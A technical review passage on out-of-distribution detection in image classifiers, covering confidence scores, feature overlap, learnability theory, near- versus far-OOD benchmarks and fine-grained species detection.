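In an even simpler test that used confidence directly, Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, to tell automobiles from trucks. When they gave it pictures of dogs, its confidence scores had almost the same distribution as for trucks, and many of the dog pictures it confidently classified as trucks were clear. Label sets this small are an extreme case, since a network that only has to separate two kinds of vehicle needs few features. These tests show the mechanism, but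 not how common it is in a classifier with a thousand classes.

Many ImageNet images contain objects from several of the dataset's classes, so more than one label is valid. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images, then tested how well classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K could separate them from ImageNet-OOD, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky assembled from classes absent from ImageNet-1K. The AUROC was only about 60%. The images with several valid labels come from the training distribution, but the classifiers were much less certain about them than about other in-distribution images.

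This figure describes a subset chosen for its ambiguity, and the effect on a full ID set depends on the share of ambiguous images in it. The AUROC of a mixed ID set is the average of the AUROCs of its parts, weighted by their size. If a fifth of the ID images had several valid labels and an AUROC of 60%, and the rest had an AUROC of 85%, the AUROC of the whole set would be 80%.

The opposite mismatch appeared in Textures, a collection of close-up photographs of patterns. On its "Striped" category, MSP, max-logit, energy and entropy all performed close to chance, in both convolutional networks and transformers. A ResNet-50 was highly confident about many of these images. This may be because ImageNet contains striped animals such as zebras and tigers, but Li and colleagues did not test this. Textures usually counts as far-OOD, so the result is another sign that a network can confuse a whole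 category with known classes even when its images don't look like any known object to a person. However, this is only one category, and they singled it out as a failure.

Their broadest measurement covers 14 ImageNet classifiers and three OOD collections: ImageNet-OOD, Textures and the wildlife photographs of iNaturalist. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for max-logit, energy and entropy, so on average each method accepted most OOD images as in-distribution. MSP's FPR95 was higher on ImageNet-OOD (about 74%) than on Textures (about 60%).

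Li and colleagues attribute these high rates to OOD images with low label uncertainty, but a high FPR95 alone cannot establish this. FPR95 depends on the threshold, which ambiguous ID images can lower, as the eight borderline dogs did. An OOD image may then be accepted as ID even though the classifier's confidence is fairly low.

### How irreducible is the error?

If the features of known and unseen classes coincide, a better score cannot separate them. To find out how much of the error comes from this overlap, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples of both ID and OOD features, an advantage no real detector has. The features came from four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and two vision transformers. They measured the linear classifier's AUROC on held-out examples and found that even it could not separate the groups cleanly on the harder OOD collections. They call the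 remaining shortfall "irreducible error" and write that no feature-based method can detect the inputs responsible for it.

That conclusion is too strong, because the probe can only draw a flat boundary. Suppose a network has a single feature, with one known class at −1, another at +1, and all unfamiliar inputs at 0. Any linear score ranks one known class above the unfamiliar inputs and the other below them, so its AUROC is 50%. An MSP detector would separate the two groups perfectly, since confidence is lowest at 0. Linear probes do much better on real features, which have hundreds of dimensions. Li and colleagues found that the probe consistently beat the best of six standard detectors at separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. The probe is a strong benchmark, but a curved boundary through the same features might do better.

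The error also depends on the network and the layer. Features are computed from the image, so they can lose information about it but cannot add any. Two images that are easy to tell apart may therefore have the same features. This seems to happen with cats and dogs in the three-class network. People can tell the animals apart, and so can a network trained with both labels. Li and colleagues agree that a dog should clearly be distinguishable from a truck or a car, and write that the difficulty lies in what training encourages the classifier to learn. Different training can also change the overlap. In Pearce and colleagues' tests, it almost vanished in networks pretrained on ImageNet, though these tests again used unrelated datasets.

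The networks' features already contained the information needed to avoid much of the error, but it was obscured by the many directions in feature space that carried no useful signal. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to a few dozen or a few hundred directions, choosing the number that worked best for each OOD collection. This raised the distance's AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the distance and the linear probe.

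The useful directions are hard to identify in advance. Those that improved detection on ImageNet-OOD worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist. Li and colleagues conclude that there is generally no way to tell which directions are reliable without access to OOD examples.

Later work weakens this conclusion somewhat. Shin and Kim agree that near-OOD inputs activate the typical features of their predicted class much as real members do, but they looked for finer deviations within each class. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each class, they kept the 16 directions most active on its training images. A new input scores as more unfamiliar the further it deviates along its predicted class's directions, relative to how much that class normally varies.

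Shin and Kim added this signal to 18 existing detectors on seven ImageNet networks, and near-OOD AUROC rose in all 126 combinations. For MSP on a ResNet-50, it rose from 76.0% to 79.3%. Adding sixteen random directions to a strong Mahalanobis detector gave no gain, so the choice of directions mattered, and Shin and Kim chose theirs using only ID data. Standard scores evidently leave usable information in the features. However, no combination reached a near-OOD AUROC of 82% on the three networks in their main comparison. They also did not compare their signal with a probe trained on OOD examples, so their result does not show how much of Li and colleagues' remaining error a better score could remove.

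### What learnability theory proves

Experiments can only test particular detectors. Learnability theory asks whether any algorithm could learn to detect OOD inputs from ID examples alone, given as many of them as it likes. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call a pairing of an ID and an OOD distribution a domain. The algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled ID examples from an unknown domain $D$ and returns a rule that classifies known inputs and flags the others. If $R_D(h)$ is the expected cost of the errors that rule $h$ makes in that domain, detection is learnable when

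$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every domain in a given set. The algorithm does not have to be perfect. With enough data, it has to come close to the best rule available, and a single algorithm has to do so in every domain.

Fang and colleagues proved that this is impossible if the set contains all domains, because the ID and OOD distributions may overlap. They proved a matching result for AUROC. As a simplified example, suppose half of all test images are ID dogs and half are OOD, and one dog in ten looks so much like a wolf that its image falls in a region $R$ of image space. In one domain, the OOD images are wolves, and all of them fall in $R$. Flagging everything in $R$ wrongly rejects a tenth of the dogs, or 5% of all test images, while accepting everything in $R$ lets in all the wolves, or 50%. In the other domain,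 the OOD images are pages of digits, and none fall in $R$. Accepting everything in $R$ now causes no errors, while flagging it still wrongly rejects 5% of all test images.

The training photographs are the same in both domains, so the algorithm must treat $R$ the same way in both. Flagging $R$ makes its error rate 5 percentage points higher than necessary when the intruders are digits, while accepting $R$ makes it 45 points higher than necessary when they are wolves. Even a million more photographs of dogs would not help the algorithm tell which domain it is in.

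Removing the overlap does not make detection possible in general. Fang and colleagues found further impossibility results for distributions that never produce the same input, under certain conditions on the rules the algorithm may choose from. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved a version without those conditions. Any finite set of ID examples is compatible with infinitely many domains, and an algorithm that guards against all of them has to reject too many known inputs.

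If a share $\alpha$ of test inputs is OOD, no algorithm can keep its expected error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every domain where in-distribution and OOD inputs don't overlap. When 1% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 0.99%, just below the 1% error rate of a detector that never flags anything.

These theorems concern the worst case over a very large set of domains, and they assume that the algorithm has no OOD examples. A real detector may face a much narrower range of OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues show that detection becomes learnable under suitable restrictions, and they interpret their results as covering image tasks in which OOD images differ clearly from ID images in both label and style, as far-OOD data does. They conclude more broadly that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

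Garov and Chaudhuri obtained more positive results by relaxing the definition to let the required number of examples depend on the unknown domain. If a known minimum distance separates all ID inputs from all OOD inputs, an algorithm can accept every input within that distance of a training example. It then never accepts an OOD input, and with enough examples it rejects few ID inputs.

They also proved that detection can be learnable without such a gap, which is more relevant to the wolf example. The two distributions must not overlap, and the density of at least one must change smoothly, no faster than a known rate. A smooth density has to fall to zero before it reaches the other distribution's region, so few of its inputs lie near the border. Near-OOD detection is therefore possible in principle, but nobody has shown that real photographs meet these conditions.

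Overlap still rules out error-free detection under either definition. But Garov and Chaudhuri note that an algorithm may be able to approach the best achievable error if it knows what share of inputs is OOD and the set of possible domains is suitable.

How far the overlap results apply to a detector depends on its input. Photographs of cats and dogs are almost never identical, so the images themselves may not overlap at all. If a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks maps cats and dogs to the same features, the overlap limits every detector that uses only those features. A detector that can also use the image, or another network's features, may avoid this limit.

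The theory also assumes that someone has already decided which inputs are OOD. Li and colleagues point out that this is ultimately the user's choice. They imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracks how often each breed occurs would typically rate a dog as a hundred times more unusual than a cat, although neither animal is new. Breed is irrelevant to someone who wants to detect other species. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic or Covariate?*, argue that the usual definition of semantic shift is itself ambiguous, and the cat shown to a dog-and-vehicle classifier is an example.

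## How large is the gap between near and far inputs?

In OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark suite by Zhang and colleagues, a standard ImageNet classifier's MSP ranks a familiar image above an unfamiliar one about 85% of the time when the unfamiliar image is far from the training classes, and about 76% when it is near. The gap depends on the score, the network, and how researchers sort the test images into near and far.

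### The standard benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5 has four standard benchmarks, one for each training dataset. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K), Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, they used an existing public ResNet-50. They computed an AUROC for each OOD dataset, then averaged the AUROCs separately for the near and far groups.

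For the CIFAR networks, the near group is the other CIFAR collection and Tiny ImageNet (small pictures of objects). The far group is MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures and Places365 (photographs of scenes). For the ImageNet networks, the near group is SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K) and NINCO (5,879 hand-selected images). The far group is iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O (a varied set of web photographs). Zhang and colleagues left out two popular collections of resized images because visible artefacts made them trivial to detect.

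The table lists near AUROC, then far AUROC, for three of the benchmarks. ASH removes a large share of an input's feature activations before computing the logits.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Max-logit | 87.52 / 91.10 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 76.46 / 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
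| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |

On CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC is only 2.7 points lower for near inputs than for far ones. On ImageNet-1K, the gap is 9.2 points for MSP, about 13 for max-logit and energy, and 17.6 for ASH. The gap is larger for the newer scores because they improve on MSP mostly for far inputs. Switching from MSP to ASH on ImageNet-1K removes 71% of the shortfall from a perfect AUROC for far inputs, but only 9% for near inputs.

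Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-OOD detection has improved more slowly partly because researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far data. The benchmark's tuning may also contribute. Unlike MSP and max-logit, which have nothing to tune, ASH has a setting for how much of the activations to remove. OpenOOD v1.5 tunes such settings on a separate set of OOD images, which for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, one of the far collections.

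### The gap on other networks

In November 2026, Shin and Kim published results on the same ImageNet-1K benchmark for seven public networks. The first three in the table are ResNets, ConvNeXt-B is a newer convolutional network, Swin-T and ViT-B/16 are transformers, and MaxViT-T combines convolutional and transformer designs. The first four numeric columns give near and far AUROC.

| Network | MSP | Max-logit | Energy | ASH | Near FPR95 of MSP |
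|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.43 / 83.00 | 70.98 / 88.10 | 70.21 / 88.20 | 72.10 / 94.28 | 69.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.02 / 85.23 | 76.46 / 89.58 | 75.89 / 89.47 | 78.17 / 95.74 | 65.68 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.06 / 86.61 | 78.69 / 89.02 | 78.22 / 88.57 | 79.68 / 93.22 | 65.33 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.28 / 82.33 | 74.68 / 73.56 | 64.82 / 52.64 | 61.78 / 66.64 | 74.09 |
| Swin-T | 76.75 / 86.30 | 75.66 / 84.80 | 73.23 / 81.32 | 46.47 / 44.64 | 71.06 |
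| MaxViT-T | 75.92 / 86.71 | 72.03 / 86.00 | 66.09 / 82.50 | 51.76 / 42.80 | 74.24 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.52 / 86.04 | 68.30 / 83.54 | 62.41 / 78.98 | 53.21 / 51.56 | 81.85 |

MSP has a gap on every network, from 4.1 points on ConvNeXt-B to 12.5 on ViT-B/16. The other scores depend much more on the network. ASH has the best far results on all three ResNets but performs close to chance or worse on the two transformers and MaxViT-T. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar drop and suspect that most methods of this kind suit convolutional networks because researchers designed them with those networks in mind.

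Shin and Kim tested 18 existing detectors on seven networks. The highest near AUROC was 82.96%, from an entropy-based score on ConvNeXt-B. Plain MSP, the oldest baseline, scored about as well on the far group, exceeding 82.96% on six of the seven networks.

Because Shin and Kim built on OpenOOD's code, we take their near FPR95 of 81.85% for ViT-B/16 to be the share of ordinary images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of near-OOD images. At that rate, it would flag about 820 of every 1,000 ordinary images, so a person would have to check nearly all of them and the detector would save almost no work. Catching 95% of far-OOD images would still mean flagging about 520. Both figures are averages over datasets, each with its own threshold. On SSB-hard alone, the detector flags 86% of ordinary images.

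An AUROC of 73.5% means that the detector scores a near-OOD image as more familiar than an in-distribution image in roughly one pair out of four. Choosing another threshold would not change this ranking.

### When far inputs are harder

On CIFAR-100 the order is reversed. MSP has an AUROC of 80.27% on the near group and 77.76% on the far group, and energy has 80.91% and 79.77%. The difference for MSP is several times larger than the variation between training runs.

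The result does not come from a single odd collection. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports MSP results of 78.47% and 82.07% for the two near collections, and 76.08%, 78.42%, 79.23% and 77.32% for the four far ones. If these figures follow OpenOOD's usual order, Tiny ImageNet is the easiest of the six, handwritten digits are the hardest, and CIFAR-10 falls within the far group's range.

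The training classes may explain part of this. CIFAR-100 includes forests, mountains and the sea, so the scenes in Places365 are closer to it than the label "far" suggests, but no CIFAR-100 class resembles a handwritten digit.

Zhang and colleagues also applied detectors that use the same ResNet-18's features directly, and some of these detected far inputs better than near ones, as is usual. A corrected form of the Mahalanobis distance reached 80.15% on the near group and 82.92% on the far group. ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far the features depart from the main directions of the training data, reached 74.98% and 81.70%. The features therefore contain information about far inputs that MSP does not use, which fits Pearce and colleagues' account of extrapolation.

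A stronger network also changes the order of difficulty. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports MSP AUROCs of 92.13% on CIFAR-10, 96.28% on Textures and 97.15% on house numbers for a pretrained model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Only Places365, at 88.37%, remained harder than CIFAR-10, possibly because its scenes resemble some of the training classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 84.19% on CIFAR-10 and 99.97% on handwritten digits for a method that compares images with written descriptions. Although that method is not a plain confidence score, its result shows that digits are not inherently hard to tell from CIFAR-100 images.

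The far group was also harder than the near group in 10 of Shin and Kim's 126 combinations of detector and network. In eight of these, the detector was close to chance or worse on both groups, so the order means little. The other two are max-logit and energy on ConvNeXt-B, where energy has a far AUROC of 52.64% and MSP has 82.33%. The common level of the logits, which MSP ignores, is probably misleading in this network.

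### Who decides what is near?

Zhang and colleagues grouped only the ImageNet collections by difficulty, so some of the ImageNet gap comes from the grouping itself. This may help explain why the gap is large on ImageNet but small on CIFAR-10 and reversed on CIFAR-100, although these benchmarks also differ in image size, number of classes and network.

The first version of *OpenOOD* grouped near and far inputs differently. *OpenCIL* (2024), a benchmark for classifiers that learn new classes over time, follows that version's groups for ImageNet. It counts iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and two other collections as near, and Textures and MNIST as far. In Shin and Kim's results for ResNet-50, MSP has an AUROC of 88.41% on iNaturalist, 84.86% on OpenImage-O and 82.43% on Textures. On these three collections, the old labels would make near inputs look about four points easier than far ones. All three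 count as far under the new labels, and the benchmark shows near inputs to be nine points harder than far ones.

The measured gap also depends on the distance measure. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They computed four distances between each OOD collection and the training data in CLIP's feature space, then used a clustering algorithm to form near, middle and far groups. For CIFAR-100, house numbers were in the middle group and Places365 was in the far group. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* cites an earlier measure, the confusion log probability, that puts Places365 among the difficult collections with CIFAR-10, and house numbers among the easier ones.

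Zhang and colleagues included in each near group a collection from the same source as the training data, so that the images would have a similar style. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, both come from a larger collection called Tiny Images. Far collections often differ from the training data in style as well as class, which may make them easier to detect. Separating the two effects requires one scale for differences in class and another for differences in style.

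### A sliding scale

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such scales in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They compare deciding when an image becomes OOD to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. They therefore measure how far an image has shifted.

They trained a rotation of CLIP's features that puts information about an image's content in one half of the feature vector and its style in the other. They trained it only on text, using pairs of descriptions that differed only in the object or only in the style. The rotation also works on images because CLIP places images and matching captions close together. To check the separation, they classified ImageNet-1K images with each half. The content half was right 67.5% of the time, nearly as often as the full vector (70.1%), while the style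 half was right 7.3% of the time.

The semantic distance of a new image $x$ from the training classes is then

$$D_{sem}(x) = \min_i \, \text{dist}\big(z_{sem}(x),\, z_{sem}(x_i)\big),$$

where $z_{sem}$ is the first half of the vector and the $x_i$ are ImageNet-1K images. In practice, Long and colleagues used the tenth-nearest image instead of the nearest, to reduce noise. They computed a style distance in the same way and divided 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K into eight levels on each scale, which gives 64 subsets. Then they tested how well detectors on a ResNet-50 could separate each subset from ImageNet-1K's test images.

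The AUROC of MSP rose by an average of 5.6 points per semantic level, or about 39 points from the most similar level to the least similar. ASH had almost the same slope. Two of the eight detectors, GradNorm and RankFeat, had slopes of only about one point per level. Long and colleagues suspect that these two detectors respond to low-level features that CLIP does not capture.

For MSP, AUROC falls almost linearly as the classes become more similar, with a correlation of 0.97 between level and AUROC. A single jump from a low plateau to a high one would have given a correlation of at most 0.87 across the eight levels. The data therefore show no sign of a natural boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD, and a benchmark can produce a small or a large gap depending on which parts of the scale it samples.

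The steepness of the slope is less certain than its direction, because it depends on how CLIP measures distance and on the images used. Some of the 64 subsets were too small to use, because images that differ greatly in content but little in style are rare in ImageNet-21K. Long and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 5,000 generated images per subset, and the slope for MSP fell to 2.3 points per level, with a correlation of 0.93. They attribute the flatter slope to patterns peculiar to generated images, which help a detector even when the content is familiar.

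### Known classes among the "unseen" images

At the most similar levels, some images labelled as new classes contain objects from known classes. ImageNet-1K has a class for African elephants, and ImageNet-21K has another for African bush elephants. A photograph labelled "athlete" may show a T-shirt, which is a known class. Long and colleagues found that a classifier was highly confident about examples like these. The benchmark counts that confidence as an error, although the classifier may have correctly recognised a class it was trained on.

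The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate. Suppose a share $c$ of the supposed OOD images really belongs to known classes and scores like any other ID image. Each of these images wins half of its comparisons by chance, so a detector whose true AUROC is $A$ per cent will appear to have

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,A + 50\,c.$$

If half the images are contaminated, a detector with a true AUROC of 90% appears to have 70%, and even a perfect detector scores only 75%. At that level of contamination, an improvement of ten points appears as five.

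As Balachandran (2026) recounts in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023 that more than half the images in some widely used ImageNet test sets contained objects from known classes. They made NINCO as a hand-cleaned replacement. In Long and colleagues' data, the AUROC of MSP was 68.0% on all of ImageNet-21K and 79.5% on the subsets with larger semantic shifts, which have fewer labelling problems. This difference overstates the effect of bad labels, because those subsets also contain classes that really are easier to detect.

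Results on NINCO show that contamination does not account for the whole near-far gap on ImageNet. On all seven of Shin and Kim's networks, the AUROC of MSP is between 1 and 8 points lower on NINCO than the average for the far group. On ResNet-50, it is 79.95% on NINCO and 85.23% for the far group. Any contamination left in the far collections would make the true gap larger than measured.

SSB-hard is harder still, at 72.09% on the same network, but its images come from ImageNet-21K, where overlapping labels are a known problem. If a tenth of them showed known classes, the figure without those images would be about 74.5%. More than a quarter would have to show known classes for SSB-hard to be no harder than NINCO. The near-group averages therefore combine two datasets that differ from each other nearly as much as the near and far groups do.

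Balachandran studied a more extreme mistake, labeling a class as OOD even though the network was trained on it. This can happen when a researcher picks a class that resembles the others to make the test difficult, but forgets to remove it from the training data. On a collection of scanned documents, a detector that should have flagged memos had an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing. The data used to define what was familiar included memos, so the detector correctly rated them as more familiar than test documents from other classes. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC for the same class rose to 91.1%.

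The detectors in this study measure distances or reactions to small changes in the network, and Balachandran did not test MSP. But MSP should have the same problem, since a classifier trained on memos is likely to assign them high confidence.

Balachandran also proposed a way to spot leaked classes without retraining the network. A simple classifier given the labels can separate a leaked class from the others almost perfectly, because the network learned to do so in training, while every detector without labels does badly. In a controlled test, checking for this pattern caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairings of training data and OOD collections. The pattern appeared only once, for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the real difficulty of separating two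 such similar collections. The standard benchmarks therefore appear to be free of this mistake.

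## What happens when the classes differ only in fine detail?

Many classifiers distinguish variants of one kind of thing, such as bird species, aircraft or car models, and the unseen classes are often further variants of the same kind. Lang mentions new species in wildlife surveys, poisonous mushrooms that resemble edible ones, and counterfeit goods. This makes confidence-based detection harder in two ways. A new species can share with a known species nearly every feature the classifier uses, which makes feature overlap especially severe. The known species also resemble one another, so the classifier is often uncertain about birds from its own training classes.

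In 2017, Liang and colleagues tested ODIN, their detector that divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters each image before computing MSP. They trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and treated the other 20 as unseen. One network produced very similar outputs for an apple, which was a known class, and a red pepper, which was not. For both pictures, the second- and third-highest outputs were close to the highest. With that type of network, MSP had an AUROC of 76.6% on the 20 unseen classes, and ODIN raised it by only 1.2 points. On cropped photographs from Tiny ImageNet, ODIN raised it by 12.8 points, from 83.4% to 96.2%.

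### Familiar birds that look uncertain

A classifier splits probability between similar classes, as with the ambiguous husky, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected this to weaken MSP on large label sets. Suppose a classifier is trained on two closely related warbler species and a finch, with the logits in that order. Its first input is a warbler from one of the two species, though it is hard to tell which, and its second is a warbler of a species absent from training.

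| Picture | Logits | Probabilities | MSP | Max-logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known warbler, species unclear | (8, 8, 0) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.50 | 8 | 8.69 |
| Unseen warbler | (7, 4.8, 0) | 0.90, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.90 | 7 | 7.11 |

MSP ranks the unseen bird as more familiar than the known one, so any threshold that accepts the known bird also accepts the unseen one. The max-logit and energy scores rank the birds correctly.

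The published evidence for max-logit as a remedy comes mostly from inputs very unlike the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on 365 types of scene, and replacing MSP with max-logit raised its average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easier to tell apart, the gain was 0.14 points. The difference fits the hypothesis, but four of the five test sets for the scene network consisted of noise, computer-generated blobs or textures. On the fifth, which contained 69 unseen types of scene, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%, and FPR95 worsened from 88% to 89%.

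Max-logit's advantage over MSP disappears on birds. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 100 bird species and tested it on other species chosen for their similarity to the known ones. The AUROC was 79.4% for MSP and 79.3% for max-logit.

The table's logits for the known warbler may be unrealistically high. Vaze, Han and colleagues argue in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) that training lowers the logits of images that are hard to classify. The loss penalises high logits for the wrong classes, and the network reduces them by shortening the feature vector, which also lowers the logit of the right class. A warbler that could belong to either species might then have logits of (4, 4, 0) instead of (8, 8, 0), and its max-logit score of 4 would be lower than the unseen bird's score of 7. In that case, max-logit would not solve the problem, even if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that similar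 classes make familiar inputs look uncertain.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to test detection of new classes without the differences in image style that separate many OOD collections from the training data. Three of its four parts each cover one kind of object, with known and unseen classes taken from the same collection of photographs.

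The bird part uses 200 species, half of them known. The collection records 312 attributes for each image, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. For each species $i$, Vaze and colleagues listed how often each attribute occurs and scaled the list to a vector $m_i$ of length one. The similarity of an unseen species $u$ to the set $C$ of known species is

$$\text{sim}(u) = \max_{c \in C} \; m_u \cdot m_c.$$

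An unseen species therefore counts as hard if it closely resembles even one known species. Vaze and colleagues ranked the unseen species by this measure and divided them into easy, medium and hard groups. They also tried a million random choices of the 100 known species and kept the choice that produced the most difficult groups, which makes the test harder than a random division would.

Vaze and colleagues graded unknown aircraft classes by manufacturer, family and variant. An unknown class is easy if none of the known aircraft come from its manufacturer, medium if it shares only a manufacturer with a known class, and hard if it also shares the family, as the Airbus A330-200 and A330-300 do. An unknown car is easy if it shares only a make with a known car, and hard if it shares the make and model but differs in body type or year. They found the car groups the most difficult to define, because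 cars with similar names do not always look similar.

The fourth part takes ImageNet-1K as the known classes and selects 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard classes from the larger ImageNet-21K. It measures difficulty by a class's total distance to all known classes in ImageNet's tree of categories. An unseen class that is very close to one known class can therefore count as easy if it is far from the rest. OpenOOD v1.5 draws its SSB-hard collection from the hard set.

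The table gives AUROCs for the max-logit score on a ResNet-50. The hard column includes the medium classes. The car results come from the later tests by Wang and colleagues, and the others from Vaze and colleagues.

| Data | Known classes | Easy unseen classes | Hard unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 88.3 | 79.3 |
| Aircraft | 50 | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Cars | 98 | 94.0 | 82.2 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 78.7 | 72.8 |

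Detection scores are 6 to 12 points lower on the hard classes. The drop is largest for cars, even though Vaze and colleagues' network classified 97.1% of the known cars correctly. Features that separate the known car models almost perfectly can still be too few to distinguish a new one.

Merging the medium and hard groups hides part of the decline. For birds, Vaze and colleagues also reported average precision, which summarises the share of flagged images that show unseen species across thresholds. It fell from 67.1% on easy species to 58.2% on medium and 47.2% on hard ones. Random flagging would score about 25% on each group.

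The number of unseen classes mattered much less than their similarity to the training classes. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of randomly selected unseen ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000, AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect more?

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also detect unseen classes better. Across three training methods and five small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. Part of this correlation comes from differences between the datasets, since handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to separate from other digits.

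Holding the data fixed gives a better test. On 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, longer training and other standard improvements raised accuracy from 64.3% to 84.2% and max-logit AUROC from 69.6% to 83.0%. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC across these improvements was 0.93. For networks of many designs trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.63 on the easy unseen classes and 0.88 on the hard ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 on both.

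These improvements can affect detection directly as well as through accuracy. In the Tiny ImageNet series, tripling the training time raised accuracy by 2.7 points and AUROC by 1.6. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, raised accuracy by 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.6. Since label smoothing improved detection more while improving accuracy less, accuracy alone is unlikely to explain its effect.

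Vaze and colleagues offer two explanations for the link between accuracy on known classes and detection of unseen ones. The first is that more accurate networks should be better calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. But calibration is measured on known classes, so a perfectly calibrated bird classifier could still be confident about every unseen species. The second, more direct explanation is that the feature vectors of known classes grow longer than those of unseen classes during training, which widens the gap in max-logit scores.

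Later results show that detection and accuracy can come apart:

- *Equal accuracy, better detection.* *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports AUROCs one to two points above Vaze and colleagues' method on the bird, car and aircraft parts of the benchmark, with closed-set accuracy maintained.
- *Lower accuracy, better detection.* Lang penalised a bird classifier for learning features that reveal a species' wider group, such as its genus or family. Increasing the penalty at first improved the detection of new species at the expense of accuracy. Beyond a certain strength, detection got worse too.
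- *A reversed trend.* Wang and colleagues found a positive relation between accuracy and detection on small datasets but an inverse one on large datasets.

Accuracy therefore seems a useful guide when comparing networks of one family with similar training, and a poor one when the training methods differ.

### Species in the field

The bird part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark has only 100 known species. Lang used iNaturalist photographs to train one network on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species. Lang trained both from scratch, because pretraining images might have included some of the "unseen" species. The unseen species fell into seven groups by taxonomic distance from the known ones, ranging from species in the same genus to plants and fungi.

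For unseen species from a known genus, the max-logit AUROC was 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. Detection generally improved for more distantly related species, but plants and fungi were harder to detect than distantly related animals, possibly because plants appear in the background of many training photographs.

Other scores did not solve the problem within a genus. Lang's ensemble of five bird networks reached an AUROC of 70.1% with max-logit and 67.0% with a score based on how much the networks disagreed. A score based on distance to the nearest training image reached 64.1%. The disagreement score did better than max-logit on the most distant groups.

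Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues (2024), in *COOD*, used Norwegian wildlife records to measure how often detectors miss OOD images at a threshold chosen for practical use. Their classifier covered 972 groups of vertebrates found in Norway, mostly at species level, and was 86.3% accurate. They set the threshold to reject 1% of the known animals that the classifier had identified correctly. Their own detector, COOD, feeds 19 measures, including MSP and several distances to training images, into a second classifier that predicts whether an image is OOD. The table shows the percentage of OOD images that each detector caught.

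| OOD images | MSP | COOD |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates not found in Norway | 28.7 | 65.7 |
| Other organisms found in Norway | 57.7 | 91.3 |
| Photographs without organisms | 55.3 | 94.6 |

MSP missed more than seven in ten of the foreign vertebrates. It also rejected about 3.7% of all images of known animals, rather than 1%, because the threshold was set without the images that the classifier had misidentified.

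COOD's large advantage should be interpreted more cautiously, because Hogeweg and colleagues trained it on images from the same three OOD collections that supplied the test images. It may have learned to recognise those collections, which would not help with new species from another source.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this problem by withholding an entire OOD collection from training instead of only a sample of its images. Their detector most similar to COOD is a small neural network that combines 13 measures. On ImageNet, it appeared to improve on a score that needs no OOD data by 4.2 points of AUROC, but the gain fell to 0.7 points when the test collection was withheld from training. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 6.8 points became a loss of 1.1. COOD's test also included only 230 foreign vertebrates, which adds to the uncertainty. The MSP results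 avoid the first problem because MSP requires no training on OOD images.

### When "some warbler" is a better answer

A detector that can only accept or reject an input must either name a species or give no answer. With a hierarchy of classes, a system can also name a wider group, whose probability is the sum of the probabilities of the species in it.

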